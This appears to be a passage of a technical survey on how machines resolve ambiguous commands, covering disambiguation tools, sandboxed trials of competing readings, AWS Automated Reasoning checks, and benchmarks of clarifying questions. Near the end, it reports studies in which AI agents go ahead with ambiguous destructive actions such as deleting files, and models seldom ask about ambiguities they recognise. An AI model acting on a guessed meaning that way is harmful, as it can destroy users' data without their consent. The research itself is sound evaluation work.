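PICK's scores were higher in every row. For the "b" strings, the dates and the accounting policy, both versions of PICK were significantly better than the list. For times, only the version with the hidden list was significantly better, and for the grading policy, only the version with the visible list was. Showing participants the candidates made no significant difference to how well PICK worked.

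The date task is the most relevant to safety because every choice on the list was wrong. In the group with only the list, 32 of 50 people chose one of the wrong patterns, and 19 of them chose the one with the swapped months. Experience helped little, since none of the 13 people in that group who routinely used regular expressions got both the dates and the "b" strings right.

However, PICK may have succeeded with dates partly because its users tend to reject every candidate. In the access-policy tasks, where one candidate was always right, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate them all. A tool that often leaves no candidates will score well when none is right. Prasad and colleagues argue that this is the safer error, because a user with no policy knows that something went wrong, while someone who picks a slightly wrong policy from a list may not notice until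 it has been in use for a while. This argument is convincing for a policy that isn't urgent, but less so for a robot in the middle of a job.

For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues gave PICK to crowd workers who were not expected to know the subject and compared them with trained participants in *Little Tricky Logic* and a 2024 study. The three tasks were rules for coloured lights, such as "red is on in exactly one state". The novices found the right formula in 56% of 150 attempts, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained groups. Most of the difference came from the rule about one red light, and the groups did not differ significantly on the other two. The trained participants had to write their formulas, while the novices judged cases, which is easier, so the result is better evidence about the value of the easier task than about how novices compare with experts.

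Even with PICK, the share of participants who failed ranged from 16% to 42% across the tasks in the table. Prasad and colleagues expect users with a real stake in the result to take more care than crowd workers. They may be right, but those users also have larger policies and less time.

### Fewer and simpler traces

A trace from a real control system can involve many variables over several steps, and a person may have to judge dozens of such traces. ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza and colleagues, simplifies each trace and reduces the number of traces.

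One example given for ARTEMIS is an aviation requirement that an aircraft "latch an autopilot pullup" when a sensor exceeds its limit, provided the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. ARTEMIS first has a language model divide the sentence into the conditions under which the rule applies, the event that triggers it and the response. The model also proposes readings of each part in structured English, a restricted language like Attempto's in which each sentence has only one translation into temporal logic. The user checks that the division has lost nothing.

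The trigger has two readings, because the rule can apply only the first time the sensor exceeds its limit or every time. The response has nine, including pulling up immediately, at the next step or eventually. Together these give up to 18 readings of the sentence, but ARTEMIS asks about each part separately. A question about the response shows only whether the aircraft is pulling up at each step and leaves out the sensor, the pilot and the failures.

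To do this, ARTEMIS needs a formula for each part alone, although the parts have a definite meaning only within a complete rule. For each part, it looks for a situation in which only that part determines whether the whole rule is satisfied. For example, if the sensor exceeds its limit once, at the start, and nothing has failed, the whole rule is satisfied exactly when the aircraft pulls up as the response requires. The user's answer about the pull-up therefore also applies to the complete formulas.

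For each question, ARTEMIS looks for a trace that splits the remaining readings about evenly. In Mendoza and colleagues' example, three traces are enough to identify the intended one among the nine readings of the response. Asking about pairs of readings, as LTLTalk does, could take eight questions.

In a test on 218 requirements from fields such as medicine, aviation and robotics, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, whereas LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average gap was smaller, with LTLTalk using 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS, or 2.52 times as many when there were more than ten candidates. ARTEMIS's traces were about three steps long and had 3.3 variables on average. It took 19 seconds on average to generate traces, but more than 40 minutes in the worst case.

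A program, rather than a person, answered every question about these traces, using a formula that an expert had approved, so it never made a mistake. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, because for 14% of the requirements the language model hadn't produced an acceptable one in 1,000 attempts. The test therefore shows how many questions ARTEMIS needs when the right reading is on the list and the user answers every question correctly.

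ARTEMIS is efficient because it removes every reading that conflicts with an answer, but this also means that one wrong answer from a real user can permanently eliminate the right reading. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all 11 would be correct only 57% of the time.

PICK instead asks more questions so that it can tolerate mistakes. In the temporal-logic tasks, which had 3, 7 and 9 candidates, successful users made a median of 8, 16 and 14 judgements. Perfect halving would have taken at most 2, 3 and 4. The difference is mainly due to requiring two downvotes and four upvotes. In early trials, when one downvote was enough to eliminate a candidate, many participants eliminated all of them, including the right one. Prasad and colleagues doubt that choosing the mathematically best question helps much when people's answers are unreliable. For a command that deletes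 files, asking a few extra questions is probably better than using a perfectly efficient search that can't recover from a wrong answer.

### Whether people know what they meant

All these methods assume that the user has a definite meaning in mind, but most of the experiments avoid testing this. PICK's participants worked from descriptions the researchers had written, and each case had a correct answer fixed in advance. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded descriptions because they didn't know what would count as success. Danas and colleagues' workers judged other people's commands, and many commented that they would have phrased the commands differently.

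Sometimes the person did not have a particular reading in mind. Prasad and colleagues imagine someone who asks for a pattern that matches the countries of "North America". That person may never have considered whether the Caribbean islands count. When a case raises that question, the person has to make a new decision, which may conflict with an earlier one.

PICK allows for this by keeping all earlier answers on the screen. If the user changes one, an eliminated candidate can return. Contradictory answers will often eliminate every candidate, which gives the user a reason to reconsider. Participants in the studies rarely changed an answer, perhaps because seeing more cases seldom changes people's minds, or because crowd workers on a fixed fee had little reason to review their answers. Prasad and colleagues suspect that real users would revise more. Changing an answer about a deletion is useful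 only before the command runs, so the machine should show all the answers together first.

There is even less evidence about tiredness. Prasad and colleagues designed PICK to ask few questions because they expect people to make more errors as the number grows, citing how people click through security warnings. They did not measure whether accuracy fell during a session. Danas and colleagues reported only each worker's average over 38 judgements, which would hide any decline. LTLTalk's worst case of 93 traces is surely too many for one sentence, but these studies don't show at what number of traces, between 10 and 93, answers start to get worse.

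Prasad and colleagues also did not test whether the order of the options affects the answer. People tend to approve what they see, so a machine that shows its top-ranked reading and asks "Is this right?" will probably get "yes" too often. Asking "Delete or keep?" is more neutral, and shuffling the options would at least prevent the same reading from always benefiting from its position.

The order in which a tool compares formulas can matter even when every answer is correct. Roy and Huang tested a learner that stopped if it could not form a question from any of the top three formulas on its list. When it ranked the formulas most similar to its current guess first, it found the right one in 64 of 100 runs, because similar formulas often expressed the same rule. When it ranked the least similar first, it found the right one in all 100.

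Roy and Huang also studied what happens when the user explains an answer. Their learner keeps all the formulas, sometimes millions, that fit the answers so far and don't exceed a certain size, so it doesn't depend on a language model to propose the right one. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. The simulated user rejects a trace in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user can also give a hint, such as that a delivery must follow every pickup. The learner needed 16 judgements with that hint and 20 without it.

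When the learner used a mistaken hint only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still found the right formula in all 100 runs. When it instead used the hint to restrict its search, a wrong answer about the type of problem cut its success to 74 runs, and a wrong statement of the requirement cut it to 58. The users were again simulated, and Roy and Huang leave human users who make mistakes to future work. But people's explanations are likely to be less reliable than their judgements of single cases, so a machine should use an explanation to help choose its next question, but not to rule out a reading.

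## Running each reading in a sandbox and comparing the effects

A sandbox trial shows everything a reading would do to the administrator's actual files, whereas a distinguishing scenario covers one case at a time, often one the tool has to invent.

### The trial step by step

For the log command, the machine makes two branches of the folder from the same moment. It runs reading A in one and reading B in the other, isolates the two runs from each other, and records every file that each run creates, changes or deletes.

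| Files in the folder | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 old logs | Deletes | Deletes |
| 50 recent logs | Keeps | Deletes |
| 12 old backups | Deletes | Deletes |
| 8 recent backups | Keeps | Keeps |
| Total deleted | 82 | 132 |

The machine then sets aside what the two records share. If *X* is the set of files that reading A deletes and *Y* the set that reading B deletes, this leaves (*X* − *Y*) ∪ (*Y* − *X*), the files that only one reading deletes. Here *X* − *Y* is empty and *Y* − *X* contains the 50 recent logs.

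The machine has to compare file names and contents, not just totals, because two readings could each delete 82 files but have few of them in common. It also has to ignore irrelevant differences, such as timestamps and the random names of temporary files. It can find these by running the same reading in two branches, because any differences between those runs can't come from the wording.

The machine can now ask, "50 of these logs are less than 30 days old. Delete them too?" If the administrator says no, the machine applies branch A's changes to the real folder and discards branch B. The trial alone could not have settled this, because neither branch records what the administrator meant.

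A trial also exposes mistakes in the code. Suppose a model writes this for reading B, using the Unix tool `find`:

```
find . -name '*.log' -o -name '*.bak' -mtime +30 -delete
```

`find` applies `-delete` only to the part after `-o` ("or"), so the command deletes the 12 old backups and no logs. A person checking the code could easily miss this, but is much more likely to notice 12 deletions where the description implies 132.

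### Readings that agree only today

If every log is old, A and B delete the same files, so the comparison shows no difference. If the command will run only once, the choice between A and B is then harmless, and the machine can go ahead without asking.

The choice matters again if the administrator saves the command as a nightly job. When the server writes a new log the next day, reading B deletes it that night, while reading A keeps it for 30 days. It is better for the machine to ask when the administrator saves the job than to repeat the trial every night and stop when the branches differ, because the administrator would probably be asleep then. To make the readings differ when the job is saved, the machine can add an invented log from yesterday to both copies of the folder and run the trial again.

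*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches automatically for small databases on which two queries give different results. One question in the test set asked how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997, and then diagnosed with Behcet's disease, did not stay in hospital. One query counted examinations and the other counted patients. Both returned 2 on the test set's own database, but they would give different results if a patient had two examinations. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the question ambiguous, since a hospital might want to know either its workload or its number of patients.

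They then rescored ten systems that translate questions into SQL. Measured accuracy fell by between 11.3% and 14.2% when the systems' queries had to match the official answers on more than the official database. In some cases the official answer was wrong, but queries evidently agree on a single database by coincidence often enough to affect the scores.

A search of small databases can still miss a difference that appears only in larger ones. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a stricter check that uses the proof checker Lean to prove that two queries return equal results on every database with the same columns. The check ignores duplicate rows, so it could miss a difference in a list of repeated payments.

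Checkers can also be wrong. According to *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026), VeriEQL, the tool that SpotIt extends, silently treated these two conditions as equivalent:

- name = 'a'
- name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'

They plainly differ, much as the two log readings do. The paper recommends that such tools report "unknown" when they can't decide. A machine that gets this answer should keep both readings.

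*VeriPIE* (2026) combines the two approaches. It groups queries by their results on the user's database, then searches for other databases on which those queries' results differ. It also flags queries that replace SUM(*x*)/COUNT(\*) with AVG(*x*). The two expressions agree unless a value of *x* is missing, because COUNT(\*) counts the row with the missing value and AVG skips it.

### Ways to make a branch

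Copying 140 files is quick, but a command may involve millions of files or a program that has been running for days. Engineers have several ways to try a change without making a full copy.

| Mechanism | What it isolates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-on-write file system | Files | Doesn't cover the memory of running programs |
| Database transaction | Rows in a database | Can block other users while it is open |
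| Container snapshot or fork | Files, memory and running programs | Can be slow if it saves all the memory to disk |
| Dry run | Nothing, because the program only reports what it would do | The report can be wrong or out of date |

With copy-on-write, a branch starts almost empty. It shares the original's files and copies one only when a program changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a copy-on-write file system built for AI agents. When a program deletes a file in a branch, BranchFS keeps the original and adds a marker, called a "tombstone", that makes the file appear deleted in that branch. After the log trial, branch A would hold 82 tombstones and branch B 132, so the machine would already have its two records.

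On a computer with 8 GB of memory, BranchFS created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Applying a branch to the original took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changed data and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte, and discarding one took less than a millisecond. Reading large files in the ordinary mode was about five times slower than reading them directly, though a faster mode removed most of the slowdown. Branching a folder is fast enough that the time it takes is no reason to skip a trial.

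Linux already had similar tools. OverlayFS uses the same layers, but it requires administrator rights and has no command for applying a branch to the original. Btrfs and ZFS can make branches only on disks that use those file systems.

In BranchFS, a link with a full path to somewhere outside the branch still leads to the real files. A script that deleted backups through such a link could delete the real backups during the trial, so the machine should check for links before the trial starts.

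A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. To try reading B on a table of files, the machine can run this:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM files
WHERE kind = 'log' OR (kind = 'backup' AND age_days > 30);
-- The database reports 132 deleted rows
ROLLBACK;
```

ROLLBACK restores all the rows, and the machine can then try reading A. It should record the results and roll back before asking the administrator anything, because an open transaction can keep other people from changing the same rows.

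A dry run is simpler still. Many tools have an option to list what they would do without doing it, such as `--dry-run` in the file-copying program rsync. This suits a single tool with a reliable option, but in a script that calls several tools, each tool would need such an option.

Some commands also depend on a program's memory, which a file system can't copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks, or copies, a running container, which is an isolated package that holds programs and their files. The copies share memory until one changes it. In tests on Innovus, a program for laying out computer chips, forking took 1.03 seconds for one design and 3.01 seconds for a larger one, compared with 86.5 and 185.7 seconds for saving the session and loading it into a new copy.

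Sharing reduced total memory use by 24% to 72%, depending on the number of copies and how much they had changed. Six copies of the larger design used 40.9 GB after some editing, compared with 62.4 GB without sharing. Chip design is a favourable case for sharing because most of the memory holds reference data that never changes.

TimeTravelContainer can also pause a branch or move its private memory to disk until someone needs it. A machine could do this with both branches while waiting for an answer.

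### Most systems branch over plans

These systems mostly use branches to try different plans or tools for one goal, and weren't designed to compare meanings. In Wang and Zheng's main example, an agent tries several fixes for the same bug and keeps the one that passes the tests. By default, BranchFS keeps the first branch to finish successfully and invalidates the others.

That rule makes sense when any working fix will do. For the log command, it would choose the wrong reading half the time, because both readings finish successfully and the faster script would win. Wang and Zheng's software library also has a mode that keeps the highest-scoring branch and another that compares branches in pairs, but the designer must supply the scoring or judging function, and no test can determine which reading the administrator meant.

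*Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong et al., 2026) also uses a first-to-finish rule. Its system, SpecBuild, installs the software a programming project needs before its tests can run. It tries several routes at once, such as different versions of a language, and returns the first result an agent considers ready. On 334 tasks, it raised the success rate by 6.4 to 12.0 percentage points over the best rival, depending on the model, and cut the average time by 22% to 42%.

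In one comparison using DeepSeek-v4-Flash, five independent agents running in parallel succeeded on 24.8% of tasks, and planning deliberately different routes raised this to 29.9%. Repeated sampling was also a poor way to find new readings of database questions, so a sandboxed trial should begin with a deliberate list of readings.

*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed for an ambiguous command. It describes BRIA, a system that works with a catalogue of 1,897 tools. When several tools or data sources could serve the same purpose, BRIA investigates each in its own branch. A language model then receives all the results together and adopts one branch, several or none.

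In one task, a user wanted the title and price of a video game that someone had bought on a certain date, but didn't say where the sales records were. BRIA opened one branch for a film database and another for a shop database, and found the purchase in the second. A rival, MCP-Zero, tried one source at a time. It found a record of an accessory without a game title and stopped without an answer.

The table gives average scores, out of 100, on 75 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test in which agents use real tools. In the version without inspection, BRIA adopted every branch automatically.

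| Model | MCP-Zero | BRIA without inspection | BRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 60.5 | 59.1 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.4 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.7 | 74.6 | 81.5 |

Comparing the branches before adopting any helped all three models here. In a second test, on artificial shopping tasks, it made no difference for two models and slightly lowered the third's score. The benefit probably depends on how many branches are irrelevant. When GPT-6-Luna branched to find which of several databases or records matched a request, BRIA beat MCP-Zero on 29 tasks and lost on 13.

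The sales request is underspecified, so BRIA sometimes branches over ways to fill in a missing detail. But it looks for the source that contains an answer, and only one source did. Both readings of the log command work, so evidence of success can't show which one was meant. BRIA's branches also use only read-only tools, and Mazhar and colleagues leave actions that change something, such as placing an order, to future work.

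### Tests with several readings of one request

The most direct tests of running and comparing readings use database questions. AIR, the system from Yin and colleagues that drops readings with matching results, also uses the results to word its question to the user. One of its examples is "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas". The database returns two places if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. AIR shows the user both readings with their results and asks which one they meant.

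AIR carries out nearly the whole procedure on a small scale, but it only reads data, so a wrong choice destroys nothing. The published scores measure whether it found the right set of readings. Yin and colleagues did not test whether its questions helped people choose.

AIR can discard readings in which the model has little confidence. It recovered 82.7% of the valid results when it kept every reading, compared with 72.2% when it kept only its first. Yin and colleagues recommend keeping more readings when missing an ambiguity would be harmful, as it would be for any command that deletes files.

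Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) had people use such a system in *PleaSQLarify*. The system generates many possible queries for a request and groups them by what they do. It finds a feature that separates the groups, such as whether a query includes a certain column, and asks the user about it. It then drops the queries that don't fit the answer and regroups the rest.

In a study with twelve people, it helped participants recognize interpretations they had not anticipated, and some of them worked mainly from the output. The study was too small to measure how often people end up with the right query. But the need seems real, because Chan and colleagues report that 31.9% of 2,459 conversations between users and SQL experts contained a request that needed clarification.

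### Messages, payments and other outside effects

A sandbox can discard only what happens inside it. Suppose someone types "Email the customers and suppliers with overdue invoices". This could mean emailing only the customers and suppliers whose invoices are overdue, or emailing every customer and only the suppliers whose invoices are overdue. If both trial runs can reach the mail server, every customer gets an email before anyone compares the results.

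Wang and Zheng say that BranchFS doesn't undo such effects. They propose "effect gating", in which the system holds each message until someone adopts the branch, and discards it if no one does. The machine could then compare two outboxes as it compares two folders. This works for an email that needs no answer, but not when the next step needs a real reply, such as a booking number. In that case, the machine can either continue with a made-up reply, which may be wrong, or stop and ask about the ambiguity before it makes the booking.

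Forking can also cause trouble if the machine has sent a payment request but the bank has not yet answered, because both branches may send the request again. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) proposes that a system should state how it treats outside effects before it allows a fork, and should be able to refuse the fork or set conditions on it. One condition could be an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognize a repeated request and pay only once. Another could be compensation, a later action that offsets the first, such as a refund, though little beyond an apology can compensate for an email that people have already read.

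*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) suggests a simpler division, in which an agent may read freely and edit files inside a sandbox, but a person must approve any action that uses passwords, reaches the network or destroys files outside the sandbox. This is a sensible default for a trial because the machine doesn't have to predict which messages matter.

### Delayed effects and imperfect copies

Some effects appear only after the trial is over. A change to a settings file may do nothing until the computer restarts. Deleting 50 recent logs may seem harmless until an auditor asks for them months later.

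The machine can handle the settings file by restarting the sandbox or moving its clock forward, but no sandbox contains the auditor. The best solution there is to keep the old state for a while after adopting a branch, so that the administrator can still recover the logs. Copy-on-write makes this easy, but the deleted files take up space until the machine discards the old state, which is a problem if the administrator wanted to free the disk.

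When a machine can't run an action safely, it can use a model to predict the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that looking one or two steps ahead takes little compute but misses later effects, while the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested a setup in which agents operated a computer by mouse and keyboard and another model chose between actions based on predicted screens. The predictions helped little when the agents already had a tutorial. Prediction errors were also a problem for the robot that learned to put a block into a hole. When a real copy is possible, running the reading in it is safer than predicting the effects.

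Even real copies differ from the original. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which tests agents on copies of online services, reports that linked views in a duplicated workspace from the note-taking service Notion can hide or alter the state that the test is supposed to check. It also reports that some tasks in an isolated browser have no visible result to compare. Two branches that differ only in effects the machine can't observe will look the same, so the machine should report what it couldn't check instead of reporting that the readings agree.

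The original may also change during the trial. Wang and Zheng prevent this by making it read-only while branches exist. That is fine for a programmer's folder, but a running server needs to write its logs. *AOSpec* (2026), which runs likely actions early in sandboxes to save time, keeps a result only if the original environment still matches the one the branch started from. Otherwise, it runs the action again. A busy log folder would almost never match exactly, so the machine could compare only the files that the readings treat differently and repeat the trial if any of those had changed.

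### When ambiguities combine

The log command has two readings if only the age limit is unclear. If it is also unclear whether a file's age is measured from its creation or its last change, there are four. Ten independent two-way choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, too many for a program that needs gigabytes of memory in each.

SpecBuild gained most of its benefit from about three branches, and its success rate rose only slowly after that. SpecBuild can ignore a fourth route if one of the others works, but three readings of a command may not be enough, because the user may have meant a fourth.

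*ARCS* (2026) suggests asking about each ambiguity separately. It lists the possible meanings at each unclear point in a database question and offers them as multiple-choice questions, or as a slider where the answer is a number. For a command with ten two-way choices, the user would answer ten short questions instead of comparing 1,024 results. A slider would also suit "Delete the old logs", especially if the machine showed how many files would be deleted as the user moved it. To save time, ARCS can prepare the queries for all combinations in advance, but this is practical only when there are few combinations.

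A trial can reduce the number of questions the machine has to ask. For ten choices with two options each, the machine starts with one combination and changes one choice at a time, which takes 11 branches instead of 1,024. If changing a choice makes no difference to the result, the machine can leave the question about that choice for later.

The machine can't drop the question altogether, because the answer to another question may make it matter again. Suppose the server created every log more than 30 days ago but updated some of them yesterday. If age is measured from creation, all the logs are old, so it doesn't matter whether the age limit covers them. If the administrator then says that age should run from the last change, the updated logs become recent, and the machine needs to know whether the limit covers them. It therefore has to repeat the trial after each answer.

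### Who compares the results

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that the children live in the state and returns the correct price for residents. The teacher checks it, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge at the door. Trying both purchases in a sandbox would have produced two prices, but only the teacher knew where the children lived.

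To find out how people deal with several results, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 48 people two questions about data, each with an analysis by an AI agent. For one question, they showed participants only the highest or the lowest of nine defensible results. For the other, they showed three or all nine. They measured how far people moved from their earlier opinion towards an extreme result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Seeing several results lowered this by about 0.28.

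It also took people more than two minutes longer, and they reported more mental effort. Showing nine results instead of three brought little further benefit. When participants saw one result, they rarely thought of a specific alternative themselves, which supports having the machine list the readings. People were less easily swayed by one result, but the study doesn't show that they chose better, because the questions had no single right answer.

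For the log command, these findings support a short comparison that starts with the difference. "Reading B also deletes 50 recent logs" is easier to judge than two lists of 82 and 132 names. With more than three outcomes, the machine could group similar ones and let the user open a group for details, but it should never put a destructive outcome in a group of harmless ones.

A language model can speed up the comparison, as in BRIA. But BRIA's software checks only that the evidence a branch cites came from that branch, and leaves the model to decide whether that evidence supports the conclusion. For a deletion, the model would still have to guess what the administrator meant after the trial, though the trial would show what each reading would delete.

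If nobody is available to answer, the machine can make only the changes that all the readings share, which for the log command means adopting branch A. When each reading deletes some files that the other keeps, neither branch is safe to adopt, and BranchFS can't yet merge parts of two branches. The machine would have to start a third branch, delete only the files that both readings delete, and adopt that branch.

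## What products and agents now do with ambiguous commands

Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services tool, carries out several steps of the procedure on ordinary text. Companies use it to check a chatbot's answers against their own rules, such as those in an employee handbook. Several language models translate each answer into logic, and the service reports an ambiguity if the translations differ. It has been generally available since August 2025.

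### How the AWS service measures agreement

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service first turns the company's document into a policy, which is a set of formal rules about named variables. One example rule gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. The models translate the exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver proves that the claim follows from the rule, and the service returns VALID. It returns INVALID if a claim contradicts the rules, and SATISFIABLE if the claim is true under some conditions but not others.

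Each model translates the text independently. A translation's confidence is the share of models that produced it or something equivalent. The company sets a confidence threshold between 0 and 1, and a translation at or above it gets a result such as VALID. If any translation falls below the threshold, the service adds a TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS finding, with up to two competing readings and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. This finding counts as more severe than the others, so it becomes the overall result.

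Suppose a company's policy allows people to delete only files older than 30 days. Its chatbot tells an administrator, "You can delete the logs and backups older than 30 days." Four of five models translate this as reading A, where the age limit applies to both logs and backups, and one translates it as reading B, where the limit applies only to backups.

| Threshold | Reading A, confidence 0.8 | Reading B, confidence 0.2 | Overall result |
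|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Below threshold | Below threshold | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| 0.7 | VALID | Below threshold | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| 0.2 | VALID | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |

A useful scenario here would again be a log from last week, which the administrator could delete only under B.

AWS tells developers that a lower threshold flags fewer inputs. Under the steps above, however, a warning disappears only when every translation reaches the new threshold. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would not remove the warning.

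If all five models chose A, the confidence would be 1.0 and no threshold would produce a warning. Semantic collapse could easily cause this, since language models tend to apply such a condition to both nouns. The limit of two readings is another weakness, because the sentence has four if it is also unclear how to measure a file's age.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees", but these apply only after language models have translated the input for the solver. The solver's proof is sound, but the translation can contain mistakes. A VALID result also covers only what the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service might return VALID, although it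 would probably list the fake note as untranslated.

### Statements, not commands

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks compare statements against a policy and don't carry out commands. *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* gives the example request "Apply a 20% discount to my order and confirm it is done". The service checks the chatbot's reply, and by then a chatbot with access to orders might already have applied the discount. To prevent a wrong deletion, a developer would have to make the model state what it is about to delete, check that statement, and only then let the model act.

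The service also only reports its findings and never blocks anything, so the company's software determines what happens next. If a developer forgets to mark the text that needs checking, two of the three ways of calling the service skip the check without an error message.

When a translation is ambiguous, AWS recommends asking the user a question based on how the readings differ. Its sample chatbot does this, but continues if the user doesn't answer in time. DWIM's CAUTIOUS mode had the same rule. This timeout does little harm when the chatbot is only rewriting an answer about parental leave, but a developer who reused the sample for an agent that deletes files would need to remove the timeout.

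The user can't always settle the disagreement between the models' translations, because the cause may lie in the policy. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a policy with two variables, tenureMonths and monthsOfService. Some models record "2 years of service" under the first and some under the second. The two translations mean the same thing to a person, but the solver can't merge them because it has no rule connecting the variables. Models may also differ on whether to write 5% as 5 or 0.05, or whether to convert two years into 24 months.

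These warnings are like the false alarms that arise when one of several generated programs contains a mistake. An employee who has worked for two years has nothing to clarify, so the company must merge the variables or describe them better. AWS recommends this over lowering the threshold, except as a last resort. Asking the user makes sense for "Can they take leave?", where "they" could refer to different types of employee.

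### Answering first and showing the assumption

Wolfram|Alpha, a website that answers factual questions by calculation, usually doesn't wait for clarification. In an example from Wolfram's guide for developers, the reply to the query "properties of diamond" includes the assumption that diamond is a mineral and a setting for treating it as a material instead. Wolfram Alpha's patent *Method and system for responding to queries in an imprecise syntax* describes the general method, in which the system works out several possible assumptions, answers using one and lets the user switch to another.

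SHRDLU sometimes stated its assumption in the same way. Stating the assumption works well for questions because a wrong first answer wastes only a few seconds. With a deletion, the user would see the assumption too late to recover the files, unless the system showed it before acting or kept a copy.

Programmers can also get the whole list of possible readings. Wolfram Research's *InputAssumptions* (2010) documents a setting that returns all the possible assumptions for a query, or fixes one in advance. Wolfram Research's *AmbiguityList* (2014) describes a data structure in the company's programming language that can store the ambiguous words, the possible results and a description of the choice behind each. Ambiguities can also be nested. A programmer could therefore make a script stop whenever the list has more than one entry.

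### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Most people now give their commands to general-purpose language models and agents, which have no separate step for listing readings. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether such models ask about ambiguities they can recognize. It used 1,000 general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because each film version has a different answer.

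Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but when they had to answer them, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5%. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages improved their answers, but seem to have worked mainly as a sign that the question had an answer.

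The gap between recognition and behaviour is real but smaller than it appears from the first figure. Several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition came from a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and correctly labelled about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

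Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models more for answers that people rate as helpful than for clarifying questions. They did not test this explanation. The models were also old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and they were answering questions rather than carrying out commands, where a guess does more damage.

Coding agents do much better when told to ask. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems. One removed the goal, one removed necessary details, and one replaced exact terms with vague ones, such as "organize" for "sort". Eleven agents worked on these tasks with a simulated user who answered from a script. The agents had instructions to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, so the test measures how well they ask on request, not whether they would ask unprompted.

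| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn at which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 74.8% | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.58 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 |

The last column counts only the details an agent recovered, so an agent with a low number may have missed many. Aider and Codex are both coding tools that ran on GPT-5, yet Codex recovered nearly twice as many details. The software around a model probably affects how well the agent asks clarifying questions.

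One task was to "organize" a list of items by their ID. GPT5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to ask about the order, and CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking. GPT5-Coder usually put all its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about a second missing detail only after the user had supplied the first. None of the agents had a method like REVOIR's for deciding whether a question was worth asking.

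Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o write code for some of the tasks without asking questions. It solved 8.94% of them, compared with 89.02% after clarification. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of asking in ordinary use, because some of the requests were impossible to guess. For example, one request was "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them", and the intended function added up the even numbers.

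### Agents that carry on when they should stop

An agent that asks about everything would do well on a test that contains only unclear tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is clear and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop. An agent scores only if it acts on the first and either asks or refuses on the second. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

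Liu and colleagues ran 17 models in sandboxes with tools for jobs such as sending email and deleting files. For tasks that should change something, a program checked the log for the relevant action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message amounted to stopping. The agent had to pass both checks, so one that deleted a file and then expressed doubts failed.

On the pairs with an ambiguous action, scores ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 both scored 50.0%, but the newer GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%. Each type had 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each pair once, so a few pairs account for much of the difference between models. Most failures came from models going ahead with the ambiguous task. On average, models completed the clear task 37 percentage points more often than they stopped on the ambiguous one.

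A refusal counts as much as a question in these scores, so they probably overstate how often the agents asked. However, Liu and colleagues tested models available in May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Stronger models may not close the gap by themselves, because within each model, success on the clear task of a pair did not predict success on the other.

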